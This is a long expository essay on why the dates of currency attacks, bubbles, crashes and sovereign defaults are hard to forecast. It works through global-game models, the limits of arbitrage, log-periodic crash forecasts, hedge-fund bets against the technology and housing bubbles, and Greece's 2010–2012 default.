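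Kuran deliberately chose revolutions that had surprised people, so his cases cannot show how often regimes fall without warning. The theory is also hard to refute, because it can attribute a hated government's fall to a change in somebody's threshold and its survival to a gap in the thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko list studies that use related models to explain audience booing, crime sprees and failed share offerings, among other things. The most useful part of Kuran's theory for forecasting is the distinction between supporting a government and staying silent about it. A secret ballot or an anonymous survey can show that a government has little private support and is therefore vulnerable, but it cannot reveal the thresholds, which also depend on what people fear and what they expect of their neighbors.

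### One tipping point

In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that models in which an attack has two possible outcomes rely on the unrealistic assumption that every trader knows exactly how strong the peg is and knows that the others know it too. If each trader has a slightly different estimate of its strength, only one outcome may remain.

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, set out a simple model that applies to currency pegs, banks, debtors and dictators. The strength of the regime, θ, is the share of people who must attack to bring it down. Someone who attacks gains 1 − c if the regime falls and loses c if it survives, and someone who stays out gets nothing. Attacking is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is at least c. If θ is zero or less, the regime falls without any attack, and if θ is above one, it survives even if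 everyone attacks. When θ is between these values and everybody knows it, the regime falls if everyone attacks and survives if no one does.

Suppose instead that each trader has a private estimate of θ with a small random error. A trader with a very low estimate attacks whatever the others do, because the regime will probably fall anyway. A trader with a slightly higher estimate realizes that some others must have very low ones and will attack, so attacking is worthwhile for them too. Traders with very high estimates never attack, and similar reasoning extends this to traders with slightly lower estimates. Repeating both steps leads to a single threshold, and traders attack only if their estimates are below it.

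If the private estimates are very accurate, the regime falls when θ is below 1 − c. A trader on the borderline cannot tell whether most others are more or less pessimistic, so they consider every share of attackers between zero and one equally likely. They therefore expect the attack to succeed with probability 1 − θ, and are indifferent about joining it when that probability equals c. With c = 0.4, a peg that 59% of traders must attack to break will fall, and one that requires 61% will survive.

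The result holds only if private information is accurate enough relative to shared information. Angeletos and colleagues give the condition as β ≥ α²/2π, where α and β are the precision (one divided by the variance) of the shared and private information, respectively. For example, if the shared information about θ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in private estimates must have a standard deviation of no more than about 0.63. If the error is larger, two outcomes can again be possible.

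With a single tipping point, a model can again give a failure date, at least in principle. In a later model by Morris and Shin, the strength of the peg changes at random from one period to the next, and everyone sees it at the end of each period. The peg falls the first time its strength drops below the tipping point, much as a firm defaults when its assets fall to a barrier. But a forecaster would have to measure that strength very accurately, because a small error near the tipping point reverses the forecast.

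### What survival teaches

Real speculators can learn from a failed attack and try again. Angeletos and colleagues studied this by extending the game to many periods. The regime's strength stays the same throughout. In each period, every trader receives a new private estimate of that strength and decides whether to attack. Traders cannot see how many others attacked in earlier periods, but they know that the regime has survived.

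The first period is the same as the single attack just described. Suppose c = 0.5, the shared belief about the regime's strength has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and each trader receives one private estimate a month, whose error also has a standard deviation of 1. In the first month, everyone with an estimate below −0.57 attacks, which brings down any regime with a strength below 0.22. If the strength is actually 0.35, about 18% of traders attack, fewer than the 35% needed, and the regime survives.

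Everybody now knows that the strength is above 0.22, and knows that everybody else knows it. Even the most pessimistic trader can no longer believe that the regime will fall by itself, so nobody attacks unless they expect others to. It is therefore always possible that attacks stop for good after the first month, and without new information that would be the only possible outcome.

As new estimates accumulate, traders rely more on them and less on the shared belief and what they learned from the first attack. A trader whose estimates average 0.3 after four years has good reason to think that the regime is only a little stronger than the failed attack proved it to be. In the example, another attack becomes possible in the 49th month.

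| Month | What everyone knows about the regime's strength | Attack | Regimes it would bring down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the initial shared belief | Certain | Below 0.22 |
| 2 to 48 | Above 0.22 | Impossible | None |
| 49 | Above 0.22 | Possible | Below about 0.42 |
| Much later, if none since month 1 | Above 0.22 | Possible | Close to 0.5 and below |

If the strength is 0.35, an attack in the 49th month would involve about 62% of traders and bring down the regime. The model is equally consistent with all traders waiting until the 60th month or the 200th, or never attacking again. It doesn't assign probabilities to these outcomes, so a forecaster cannot get a hazard rate from it, but can still use it to identify a period when an attack cannot happen.

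A failed second attack would start another quiet period. If the regime's strength is 0.45, about 34% of traders attack in the 49th month and the regime survives. Everyone then knows that its strength is above about 0.42, and in this example a third attack is possible only after more than a thousand further monthly estimates. The wait would be shorter if information arrived faster. Angeletos and colleagues call the quiet periods "tranquility" and the periods when an attack can occur "distress", and a regime can pass from one to the other without any change in its fundamentals. The two attacks on Sweden's currency in 1992 are consistent with this pattern, but also with Krugman's account of a government with uncertain resolve and a worsening economy, and the dates of the attacks alone are not enough to tell which is right.

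Angeletos and colleagues wrote that fundamentals may determine whether a regime eventually falls but not the timing or number of attacks. In the example, this is strictly true only of strong regimes. A regime with a strength of 0.6 will never fall, although traders may attack it any number of times. A regime below 0.22 falls in the first month. Between 0.22 and 0.5, fundamentals determine neither the date nor the eventual outcome, because traders may or may not attack again. A peg that is certain to fall on an uncertain date requires a further assumption, such as the steadily worsening fundamentals in a 2005 model by Fernando Broner, which they cite. Devaluation is inevitable in that model, but the date still depends on what speculators expect of one another.

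### The assumptions, and shocks to the fundamentals

Whether attacks can recur depends on people's initial beliefs. If they share a belief that the regime is weak, the first attack is large. If the regime survives it, people become so confident in its strength that nobody attacks again, so only the first date matters. If they initially think the regime is strong, as in the example, the first attack is small, its failure reveals little about the regime's strength, and any number of further attacks can follow. When c is above one half, there can also be an intermediate range of initial beliefs in which the number of attacks may be limited. The number of possible outcomes can be infinite only if private information also keeps improving without limit and the game has no fixed end.

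To keep the mathematics manageable, the model also assumes that no trader is big enough to matter alone, which excludes large speculators like George Soros. Traders do not run out of money, and what they gain or lose in one period does not depend on their actions in another. If they can see roughly how many people joined the last attack, they may learn from a large failed attack that the regime only just survived, and a second attack can follow immediately. Bad enough public news about the regime's strength makes an attack possible in any period, so more than one outcome is possible whatever people believed at the start. Even a forecaster who knew the regime's true strength would therefore have to guess the news.

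The government can discourage attacks by raising their cost, c, for instance through higher interest rates. The c needed to deter an attack rises as traders learn more. In the example, the government could prevent an attack in the 49th month by raising c to just over 0.50, but it would need about 0.56 in the 100th month and eventually 0.78. Angeletos and colleagues note that this defense may postpone a crisis without preventing it, because at some point the government can no longer afford it. A forecaster who had predicted an attack in the 49th month would then be wrong about the date, even though the regime was no stronger.

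Finally, the basic model keeps the regime's strength constant, but a bank's losses or a country's unemployment rarely stay constant. Angeletos and colleagues added random shocks to the regime's strength. If everyone can see the shocks, a bad shock can end a quiet period and a good one can start a new one. A bad enough shock makes an attack certain, which cannot happen after the first period in the basic model. The date of the attack then depends on when the shock occurs, so a forecaster would have to predict the shock to predict the attack.

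If nobody can see the shocks, survival is weaker evidence of the regime's strength, because the regime may have been lucky last time. A few very pessimistic traders may then attack in every period. As long as the shocks are small, the earlier results hold approximately, with quiet periods in which any attack is tiny. If the shocks are large, surviving an attack last year is little evidence that the regime could survive one now. The traders then face something close to Morris and Shin's single attack, and if their private information is accurate enough, there is only one possible outcome in that period.

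## Why early short sellers lose money, 1997 to 2010

Real speculators can run out of money, unlike those in models of currency attacks, because professional investors mostly bet with other people's money, and those people may ask for it back before the collapse.

Suppose a fund buys a credit default swap on a weak borrower. It pays a premium of 5 a year for every 100 insured and will receive 60 if the borrower defaults. The true hazard rate is 0.2 a year, so the insurance is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12 a year, more than twice what the fund pays. On average, over a five-year contract, the fund would pay about 16 in premiums and receive about 38.

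The borrower still has a 67% chance of surviving two years, by which time the fund would have paid 10 in premiums and received nothing. If the fund raised 25 from investors for every 100 insured, enough for five years of premiums, it would have lost 40% of their money. If investors withdraw after that loss, the fund has about a two in three chance of failing, even though it estimated the risk exactly. A buyer who could keep renewing the insurance at the same premium would lose money only if the borrower survived more than 12 years, which has a 9% chance.

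Investors who understood the bet would probably stay. Suppose they first thought two hazard rates were equally likely: the manager's rate of 0.2, and a rate of 0.083, at which a premium of 5 is fair. Two years without a default would lower the manager's chance of being right from 50% to 44%, and the insurance would still be worth about 8 a year.

The fund could also divide the same insurance equally among ten such borrowers whose defaults were unrelated. Two defaults within two years would then be enough for a profit, and the fund would lose money only about 11% of the time. Someone betting on the collapse of one country cannot spread risk this way, and betting against many mortgages spreads it less than it seems to, because mortgages tend to default together.

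### Other people's money

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models investors who do not understand a manager's bet and judge the manager only by past returns. The title refers to the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a price they know is wrong. The model concerns an underpriced asset, but the same reasoning applies in reverse to an overpriced one.

"The Limits of Arbitrage" (1997) gives a numerical example, rescaled here, in which an asset is worth 100 and everyone will recognize this in the third period. In the first period, pessimistic traders would push the price down to 70, but informed traders spend all the 20 they have and keep the price at 90. In the second period, the pessimism deepens and the price drops to 76.4. The informed traders' holdings lose 15% of their value, and their clients withdraw a little money, leaving the traders with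 16.4. The informed traders have to sell part of what they own, even though anyone who buys now is certain to gain 31%, compared with 11% at the earlier price.

If they think the chance of such a fall is above 35%, they hold some money back at the start. With a 50% chance, for example, they invest only 17.4 in the first period and the price is 87.4. The fear of withdrawals therefore makes the price less accurate even before anyone withdraws.

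These traders know the true value and the date when everyone else will accept it, yet they still lose money before then. An investor waiting for a collapse with no fixed date is in a worse position. The same problem arises with Greek default swaps, long-dated prediction contracts and bets against AI companies.

A fund can reduce the danger by forbidding withdrawals for a year or more. Shleifer and Vishny thought such terms were uncommon because clients did not want to be stuck with a bad manager. The terms also do not protect a fund from its lenders, who can usually demand repayment as soon as the collateral loses value.

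### Why informed traders wait

Informed traders may also hold back even when they have plenty of money. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, considered a price that corrects only when enough traders act, while each has to guess when the others will. Acting early is expensive because a short seller earns little or no interest on the cash from the sale, has to set aside more cash as collateral, may pay a fee to borrow the shares and may have to return them at a bad moment. If these costs total 10% of the price a year and the price will eventually fall by half, the bet is worthwhile only when the hazard rate of the correction is above 0.2 per year. Traders therefore delay, even though the correction in the model is certain to come by a set time.

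*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) analyzes the case where waiting is itself profitable because the price is still rising. Suppose technology shares are growing 40% a year above the return on a safe investment. Real improvements justify the rise at first. At some point they no longer do, but enthusiastic buyers keep the price climbing at the same rate. Over the next three years, professional traders notice one after another that the shares are overpriced. When half of these traders have sold, the enthusiasts cannot buy any more, and the price falls to its true value.

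Nobody knows when the overpricing began. A trader who has just noticed it could be the first to notice, the last, or anywhere in between, and each possible start date seems equally likely to her.

She can work out when to sell by assuming that all the others wait equally long after noticing. Half of the traders notice within a year and a half, so the crash comes a year and a half plus that waiting time after the overpricing began. If the price is still rising when her own wait is over, the overpricing must have begun less than a year and a half before she noticed it. The crash is then equally likely to come at any time in the next year and a half, which gives a hazard rate of 1/1.5, or 0.67 a year. Staying in earns her 40% a year, and a crash would cost her the overpriced part of the price. Her expected loss from a crash equals her gain from staying in when that part reaches 0.4/0.67, or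 60%. It takes about 2.3 years to grow that large. Subtracting the year and a half leaves about nine and a half months, which is how long every trader holds on after learning that the shares are overpriced.

| Years since the overpricing began | Traders who know | Traders who have sold | Overpriced part of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26% | 0% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 24% | 45% |
| 2.3 | 76% | 50% | 60%, followed by the crash |

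By the time of the crash, three quarters of the professional traders know about the overpricing, and enough of them to cause a crash already knew nine months earlier. Krugman's backward induction requires traders to know what the others know, so it does not bring the crash forward the way it did the collapse of a doomed currency peg. Half of the traders know about the overpricing after a year and a half, but it takes three years for half of them to know that half know, and the crash has happened by then.

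The overpricing would last longer if professional traders took longer to notice it, or if more of them had to sell to cause a crash. Their selling may not end it at all. If the enthusiasts gave up on their own once overpricing made up half of the price, too few professionals would have sold by then to cause the crash, so its date would depend entirely on the enthusiasts.

### Why minor news can start a crash

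Traders who are all waiting for one another to sell may treat unimportant news as a signal to sell, even if it contains no information about the shares. Suppose such news is rare, and everyone who knows the shares are overpriced expects the others who know to sell when it arrives. If it arrives after 1.6 years, 53% of traders know by then and sell together, and the crash happens about eight months early.

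If the same news comes after 1.4 years, only 47% sell and the price holds. When the sell-off fails, traders learn that the overpricing began less than a year and a half ago. They buy their shares back, and for a while the price is safer than before. A forecaster who knew the news was coming would therefore also need to know how many traders were ready to act on it. This would fit Dornbusch's example of Turkey, where the failure of a bank's Romanian subsidiary set off a currency collapse.

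A sudden fall in price can also be a signal, but acting on it is riskier, because traders who sell after the fall must pay more to buy back in if the market recovers. Abreu and Brunnermeier suggest that traders respond to different signals at different times. Trade figures moved markets in the 1980s, but in the late 1990s traders ignored them and listened to Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. A date known to everyone in advance, such as Friday, April 13, 2001, has no effect in the model, because traders would try to sell just before it.

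### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Hedge funds, which invest money for wealthy clients and institutions, can sell short, so they should have been among the first to bet against overpriced technology shares. To test this, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, collected the quarterly reports that 53 hedge fund managers had to file on their American shareholdings between 1998 and 2000. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. The prices of these shares quadrupled in about two years, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of 2000.

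When the market peaked in March 2000, the funds had 31% of their shareholdings in technology, compared with 21% for the whole market. That share had risen from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999. The funds' reports left out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated these from the funds' returns and found that they did not offset the technology holdings. Even specialists in short selling did not target technology stocks in particular until after July 1999.

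The funds also seem to have sold at good times. On average they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. Their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% in the following quarter. This suggests that many managers were skilled, but the data cover only 12 quarters, and luck could explain a result this large.

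*Market Bubbles and Crashes* (Kaizoji and Sornette, 2008) warns that evidence about successful hedge funds may be circular, because unsuccessful funds disappear. This is less of a problem here, since Brunnermeier and Nagel chose their managers from lists published before 1998. Research by the economists Battalio and Schultz, which Kaizoji and Sornette describe, is a more serious difficulty. Battalio and Schultz found that ordinary investors could have bet against internet shares cheaply by using options. Hardly anyone did, and they concluded that the overpricing was less obvious then than it looks now. If they are right, the cost of short selling explains little about this bubble, and some of the funds may have stayed invested because they were not sure there was a bubble.

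### Technology, housing and Japanese bonds

Tiger Management, run by Julian Robertson, was one of the largest funds to refuse. It sold almost all of its technology shares in 1999, and its returns suggest that it was betting against the sector on balance. Its clients could see that other funds were making more. In October 1999 Tiger doubled the notice they had to give before withdrawing money, from three months to six, but its Jaguar fund still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced the firm's closure in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall. (Tiger had also lost heavily on other bets, including one on the yen in 1998, so the technology boom was not its only problem.)

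In the spring of 1999, George Soros's firm bet on a crash too early. In the third quarter it raised technology from less than 20% of its shareholdings to about 60%, and clients put new money into its Quantum fund. It still held many of those shares when prices fell in 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," said Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed Quantum and resigned that April. The firm survived, so being late cost it less than being early.

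The best-known bets against American housing succeeded, but one nearly ended as Tiger's had. In May 2005, Michael Burry, who ran a small California fund, Scion Capital, began buying default swaps on bonds backed by risky mortgages. He had reason to expect trouble in a particular period, because many of the mortgages charged a low interest rate for two years and a much higher one afterwards. In a 2010 New York Times article, he wrote that he had told his clients in 2005 and 2006 to expect the mortgage market to melt down in the second half of 2007, a forecast that proved very accurate.

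Burry's clients nearly left before his bet paid off. A fund that pays 2% a year to insure bonds worth three times its capital loses 6% of that capital annually. His fund, Scion, lost about 18% in 2006, while American shares rose. Michael Lewis recounts in *The Big Short* (2010) that many investors demanded their money back, including Burry's first major backer. Burry moved the swaps into a separate account that didn't allow withdrawals, and some investors threatened to sue. The swaps made large profits in 2007 and 2008.

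Robertson and Burry were both right too soon, and the most important difference between them may have been that Burry could refuse withdrawals. John Paulson, who made far more money than Burry from the housing collapse, had an easier time. He opened a fund to bet on it in mid-2006 and had large gains by the following February. We can't infer from these examples how often such bets succeed, since few people remember an investor who bet against American housing in 2002 and gave up in 2005.

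Bets against Japanese government bonds failed so regularly that traders called them the widow-maker. Japan's public debt passed 100% of national income in the late 1990s and 200% around 2010. Short sellers expected lenders to demand higher interest, which would lower the price of existing bonds. Instead, the yield on ten-year bonds fell from about 2% in early 1999 to less than 0.5% in June 2003, and below zero in 2016. An immediate fall from 2% to 0.5% raises the price of a ten-year bond with a 2% coupon from 100 to about 115, and a short seller loses the difference. Kyle Bass, an American fund manager who had profited from the housing collapse, was among those who made the same bet after 2009.

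The Bank of Japan could create the money to buy the government's bonds, and it eventually owned about half of them. From 2016 to 2024 it also held the ten-year yield near a target of about zero. Yields rose as it loosened and then abandoned this policy. By early 2026 the ten-year yield was above 2%, its highest since the 1990s, and people who had sold bonds short a few years before had made good profits. Someone who had sold short in early 1999 had waited 27 years for the yield to return to its starting level. Japan had not defaulted, so only the forecasts of higher interest rates had come true. The timing of the rise depended largely on when the central bank would stop buying bonds, which was hard to predict from the size of the debt.

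### A crash date in the price

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the price rises steadily until the crash and gives no warning of the date. The physicist Didier Sornette and several colleagues argue that real prices do contain a warning. *Critical Crashes*, by Johansen and Sornette, compares a market before a crash to iron becoming a magnet, as millions of tiny magnets inside it influence their neighbors until they all point the same way. Traders likewise imitate one another, and if enough of them decide to sell, the market crashes.

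They describe this with a hazard rate, h, that grows faster as it rises, according to dh/dt = Ch^δ, where C is a positive constant and δ is greater than 2. The solution is h = k/(t_c − t)^a, where k is another constant, a = 1/(δ − 1), and t_c is the critical time when the bubble ends. The hazard rate becomes infinite at t_c.

The critical time is the most likely moment for the crash, but the crash may come earlier or not at all. For example, if a = 0.5 and k = 0.5, with time in years, the hazard rate is 0.35 two years before the critical time and 1.7 one month before it. At the two-year point, there is a 68% chance that the crash comes before the final month, an 8% chance that it comes during that month and a 24% chance that the bubble ends without one. Even a forecaster who knew the critical time exactly would therefore be wrong to announce it as the date of the crash.

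Johansen and Sornette say that the crash has to remain partly random, because investors who were sure of it would leave beforehand. Those who stay need a reward for the risk, so the price has to rise faster as the hazard rate increases. This acceleration is the first part of the signal. The second part is a series of waves in the price that get shorter as the critical time approaches, each a fixed fraction of the length of the one before. The model attributes them to imitation among traders of very different sizes, from individuals to pension funds. The full equation for the price, P, is

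ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^m + C|t − t_c|^m cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ).

The analyst has to estimate all seven constants, including t_c, from past prices. The model is called log-periodic because its waves are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of the time remaining until t_c.

The gaps between the waves' peaks could be used to estimate a date. Suppose two successive peaks were eight months apart and the next came four months later. If the gaps keep shrinking by the same ratio, the following ones should be two months, one month, half a month and so on. These add up to four months, so the critical time is four months after the last peak. But the estimate is sensitive to the timing of the peaks. If the last peak had come one month later, the gaps would be eight and five months, and the critical time would be more than eight months after that peak.

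Johansen and Sornette fitted the model to the stock market crashes of 1929, 1987, 1997 in Hong Kong and 1998, and to the fall of the dollar in 1985. In the four stock markets, each wave was between 2.2 and 2.7 times as long as the next. They also tried 50 randomly chosen periods of the Dow Jones index. Six gave a good fit with similar constants, and all six came before the falls of 1929, 1962 or 1987. They learned of the 1962 fall only through the model, which makes this interesting evidence, but they already knew the dates of the 1929 and 1987 crashes. The warning was also imprecise. For 1987, the estimates began to settle about a year ahead, but several dates remained possible. For 1929, the estimated critical time was March 1930, almost five months after the crash.

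### The sealed forecasts

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues then set up a better test, with forecasts made in advance, in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009). They wanted to find out whether they could identify bubbles before they ended and forecast the end better than chance. Every week they searched thousands of price series for the log-periodic pattern. When they found a strong case, they wrote down a range of dates for the bubble's end and published only a digital fingerprint of the document, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the text. They released the documents six months later. This procedure kept the forecasts from influencing the market and prevented the group from hiding its failures.

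The first four forecasts date from November and December 2009. The group gave each window in the table a 60% probability.

| Asset | Window for the end of the bubble | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | October 27 to November 29, 2009 | Growth leveled off in the window; an 11% fall came later |
| European corporate bonds | October 27, 2009 to January 16, 2010 | Growth had already slowed one or two months before the forecast |
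| Gold | November 5, 2009 to February 25, 2010 | A 13% fall began in the window |
| Cotton | December 31, 2009 to March 16, 2010 | A 12% fall began in the window, but the price soon recovered |

Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes, cotton as a partial one and the bonds as a bubble they had spotted too late. They admitted they had not defined success beforehand. The gold forecast succeeds whether success means a fall of at least 10% that begins in the forecast window or a lasting end to rapid growth, but cotton meets only the first definition and Brazil only the second. Brazil's 11% fall came about two weeks after even the wider, 90% window had closed.

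In the third, larger set, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles on November 11, 2010 and gave windows for 25 of them. They later scored each window as 1, 0 or −1, on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 received a 1, and at least three received a −1.

At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of November 10, the last day of data that the group had used. Most of the successful forecasts may therefore reflect a single fall across many markets, which happened when most of the forecast windows were already open or about to open. Someone who had predicted only that fast-rising assets would fall that month would also have done well. To show skill better than chance, the group would have needed to compare its windows with a simple rule of that kind.

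Other researchers have questioned the method itself. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010), a study of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, objects that the method fits seven constants to very noisy data, with no statistical test of whether a pattern is strong enough to count. It also reports that some of the patterns were followed by a gentle decline, or even a further rise. Johansen and Sornette's theory allows for bubbles that end without a crash, but this makes the theory harder to refute, since a forecast crash that doesn't happen may just be one of those cases.

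The model's inventors have disagreed about what counts as a signal. *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent*, a reply to Johansen, defends dropping a rule that the exponent m must be below one before a pattern qualifies as a bubble, arguing that the frequency of the waves identifies bubbles much better. That may be true, but after each change in the rules, earlier forecasts are weaker evidence for the new ones. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) answered broader criticism in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*. They blamed several of the problems on how quickly research on the model had moved, and set out what they considered the best current practice.

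*Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models* (2021) reports that the model's average error in estimating the critical time fell only slightly as the data approached the transition, and that the improvement was not statistically significant. The transitions in that test were more extreme than financial crashes, so the result may not apply exactly to them. If it does, a forecaster using the model would learn little about the date by waiting, whereas someone watching a central bank's reserves run down can expect the forecast to improve every year.

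## Greece's default and the exit that never came, 2009 to 2018

When a government borrows in a currency it cannot print, outsiders can see when its payments are due, though it has no stock of foreign reserves for them to track. It can miss a payment only on a day when one is due and it cannot borrow the money it lacks. Greece, which adopted the euro in 2001, approached several such days between 2010 and 2015. Investors who bet early on a default made large profits, but economists who forecast that Greece would leave the euro were wrong.

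### From the deficit revision to a failed exchange

In October 2009 George Papandreou's newly elected government revealed that Greece had understated its debt and deficits for years. It raised the projected 2009 deficit from about 7% of national income to more than 12%, and the final figure was 15.6%, according to *The Greek Debt Restructuring* (Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati, 2013).

Investors reacted slowly. On January 1, 2010, insuring Greek debt for five years cost 2.83% of the insured amount a year, according to CMA (2011), a firm that compiled swap prices. If bondholders could expect to recover 40% of face value after a default, that price implied a hazard rate of 0.0283/0.6, or 0.047 a year, and a 21% chance of default within five years.

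In April the gap between Greek and German bond yields widened from 3 to almost 9 percentage points, and Greece could no longer borrow from private lenders. On May 2 the other euro countries and the IMF agreed to lend it €110 billion over three years. A week later European governments created a rescue fund for any euro country in trouble, and the European Central Bank (ECB) promised to buy government bonds. The annual cost of insuring Greek debt fell by 3.75 percentage points in one morning, as GlobalCapital's *CDS On Greece Tighten 375Bp* reported. By mid-June the cost was back above 10%, according to Central Banking's *Greek debt crisis sparks widening of almost all global CDS spreads*.

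The lenders expected Greece to return to the bond market in early 2012, but its economy kept shrinking and its reforms stalled. In October 2010 the leaders of France and Germany called for private lenders to share the losses in future crises. They meant arrangements starting in 2013, but investors concluded that any euro country might now restructure its debt. In June 2011 IMF staff could not call Greek debt sustainable "with high probability." Market prices that month implied a 74% chance of default by 2016, while the rating agency Moody's put the odds at 50-50, according to Fortune's *The Greek default trade* (2011).

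On July 21 European leaders and an association of banks announced a voluntary exchange of old bonds for new ones. The banks said they would lose 21% of their claims, but they were comparing the new bonds with immediate repayment in full, which they were not owed. Zettelmeyer and colleagues put the loss at 11.5%. At the 5% interest rate that the IMF used in its forecasts for Greece, the exchange would not have reduced the country's debt burden. The recession then deepened, and the plan was abandoned. On September 12 two-year Greek bonds yielded 64% and one-year bonds yielded 112% (Calculated Risk, *Europe*, 2011).

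### What a 98% chance of default meant

The table compares the market's estimates with what happened to someone who insured 100 of Greek debt and kept the insurance. The yields and the buyers' total payments are approximate.

| Date | Bond yield | Price of five-year insurance | Implied chance of default within five years | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2010 | 6% (ten-year) | 2.8 a year | 21% | Paid 6, received 78.5 |
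| Mid-June 2010 | 9% (ten-year) | 10.0 a year | 57% | Paid 17, received 78.5 |
| December 31, 2010 | 12% (ten-year) | 10.3 a year | 59% | Paid 12, received 78.5 |
| September 12, 2011 | 23% (ten-year) | 58 at once, then 1 a year | 98% | Paid 58.5, received 78.5 |
| June 18, 2015 | 30% (two-year) | 52.4 at once, then 1 a year | 82% | Paid 57.4, received nothing |

The cost of holding swaps nearly ruined some early bets against American housing, but it hardly mattered to people who bought swaps on Greek debt in early 2010. Greece defaulted 26 months later, and they received about 13 times what they had paid in premiums. The default also came sooner than the market expected. The swap price at the end of 2010 implied a hazard rate of about 0.18 a year, which puts the median default date nearly four years away and the chance of a default by March 2012 at only 19%.

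Washington Examiner's *Greece's risk of default increases to 98%* (2011) reported a figure that depends on a guess about how much bondholders would recover. CMA's model assumed about 40%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Greece Teeters as Default Worries Grow* (2011), and another data firm, Markit, put the chance of default at 90% at about the same time. The auction that later settled the swaps valued Greek bonds at 21.5% of face value. If buyers had expected a recovery that low, the same swap price would have implied only about a 77% chance of default. Even that figure may be too high, because buyers may pay extra for insurance against an event that would hurt their other investments.

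### Why officials could move the date

Private lenders stopped financing Greece in April 2010, but official loans let it repay each bond on time for almost two more years. The ECB also bought Greek bonds, and held €42.7 billion of them by February 2012. Its power over when Greece would default was clearest in August 2012, when Greece owed it more than €3 billion. The ECB allowed Greece's central bank to accept more short-term government debt as collateral. The government sold €4 billion of this debt to Greek banks, which could borrow against it from the central bank, and used the money to repay the ECB on August 20. A forecaster who predicted a default that month because Greece would run out of cash would have been wrong about the default, even if the cash calculation was correct.

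Officials paid because they feared that a Greek default would bring down foreign banks and frighten lenders to Portugal, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The IMF's rules barred large loans to a country whose debt it could not confidently call sustainable, so in May 2010 its board added an exception for crises that threatened other countries. The fear diminished as banks sold their Greek bonds or had them repaid. Willem Buiter, chief economist of the American bank Citigroup, wrote in *Rising Risks of Greek Euro Area Exit* (2012) that by early 2012 foreign banks had cut their lending to Greece by more than 60% from its 2009 level, to around €80 billion. He argued that creditor countries now had less to lose from letting Greece leave the euro and so were less willing to pay. A forecaster could follow these bank figures but could not get a particular date from them.

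Governments in debt also have their own reasons to wait. Timothy Kehoe, who had criticized Krugman's backward induction, analyzed them with Juan Carlos Conesa in *Gambling for Redemption and Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*. In their model, a government with a lot of debt to renew is vulnerable to a run by its lenders. Normally it should cut spending until its debt is low enough to make a run impossible. But in a recession it may do better to keep borrowing, because a recovery would raise tax revenue and make the debt manageable. If the recovery doesn't come, the government is left with more debt and is more vulnerable to a run.

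Suppose a default today would cost a country 10% of a year's income, and a default next year, with more debt, would cost 14%. If there is a 30% chance that a recovery will make default unnecessary, waiting costs 0.7 × 14, or 9.8%, on average, so the government should wait. If the chance is 20%, waiting costs 11.2%, and the government should default now. A finance minister who expects to lose the job after any default would wait in both cases, because waiting brings another year in office and some chance of a recovery. The default then comes when lenders stop lending, so its date depends more on them than on the minister.

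Some evidence suggests that politicians are right to fear default. Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza, in *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (2009), found that ruling parties lost an average of 16 percentage points of the vote after a default. In half of the cases, the head of government changed that year or the next, about twice the normal rate. But the number of cases is small, and countries usually default during recessions, when governments would lose votes anyway. The Greek case is hard to interpret for the same reason. Papandreou resigned in November 2011, four months before the default, and his party fell from 44% of the vote in 2009 to 13% in May 2012, but voters may have been punishing it for spending cuts and mass unemployment. Panizza and Eduardo Levy Yeyati also found that economies tend to shrink before a default and start growing again soon afterwards, which suggests that a country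 may suffer much of the damage while its government is still trying to avoid defaulting.

Zettelmeyer and colleagues thought the decision in April 2010 to delay restructuring was defensible, because it gave Greece a chance to adjust and the rest of Europe time to prepare. They thought further delay was unjustified after early 2011, when the rescue program was clearly failing. They estimated that a deep restructuring in mid-2011 would have saved at least €10 billion that Greece instead paid to holders of maturing bonds.

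### The exchange of March 2012

In October 2011 European leaders asked private lenders to give up half of what Greece owed them. A bond worth €14.4 billion fell due on March 20, 2012, and Greece could not repay it without new loans, so both sides had a deadline. On February 6 Buiter predicted that they would reach a deal before then, that Greece would probably have to force some bondholders to accept it, and that credit default swaps would probably pay out. He was right about all three. He could forecast the default much more precisely than anyone could have in 2010 because the payment date was known and only six weeks away.

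Investors had seriously doubted that the swaps would pay. A swap pays out after a restructuring only if the new terms bind every holder of the debt, so it would not pay if banks accepted losses voluntarily. Euromoney's *Greek solution unlikely to trigger CDS* reported in September 2011 that prices implied a certain default, even though a growing number of investors thought the most likely outcomes would pay them nothing. Some banks had already started selling their swaps in July.

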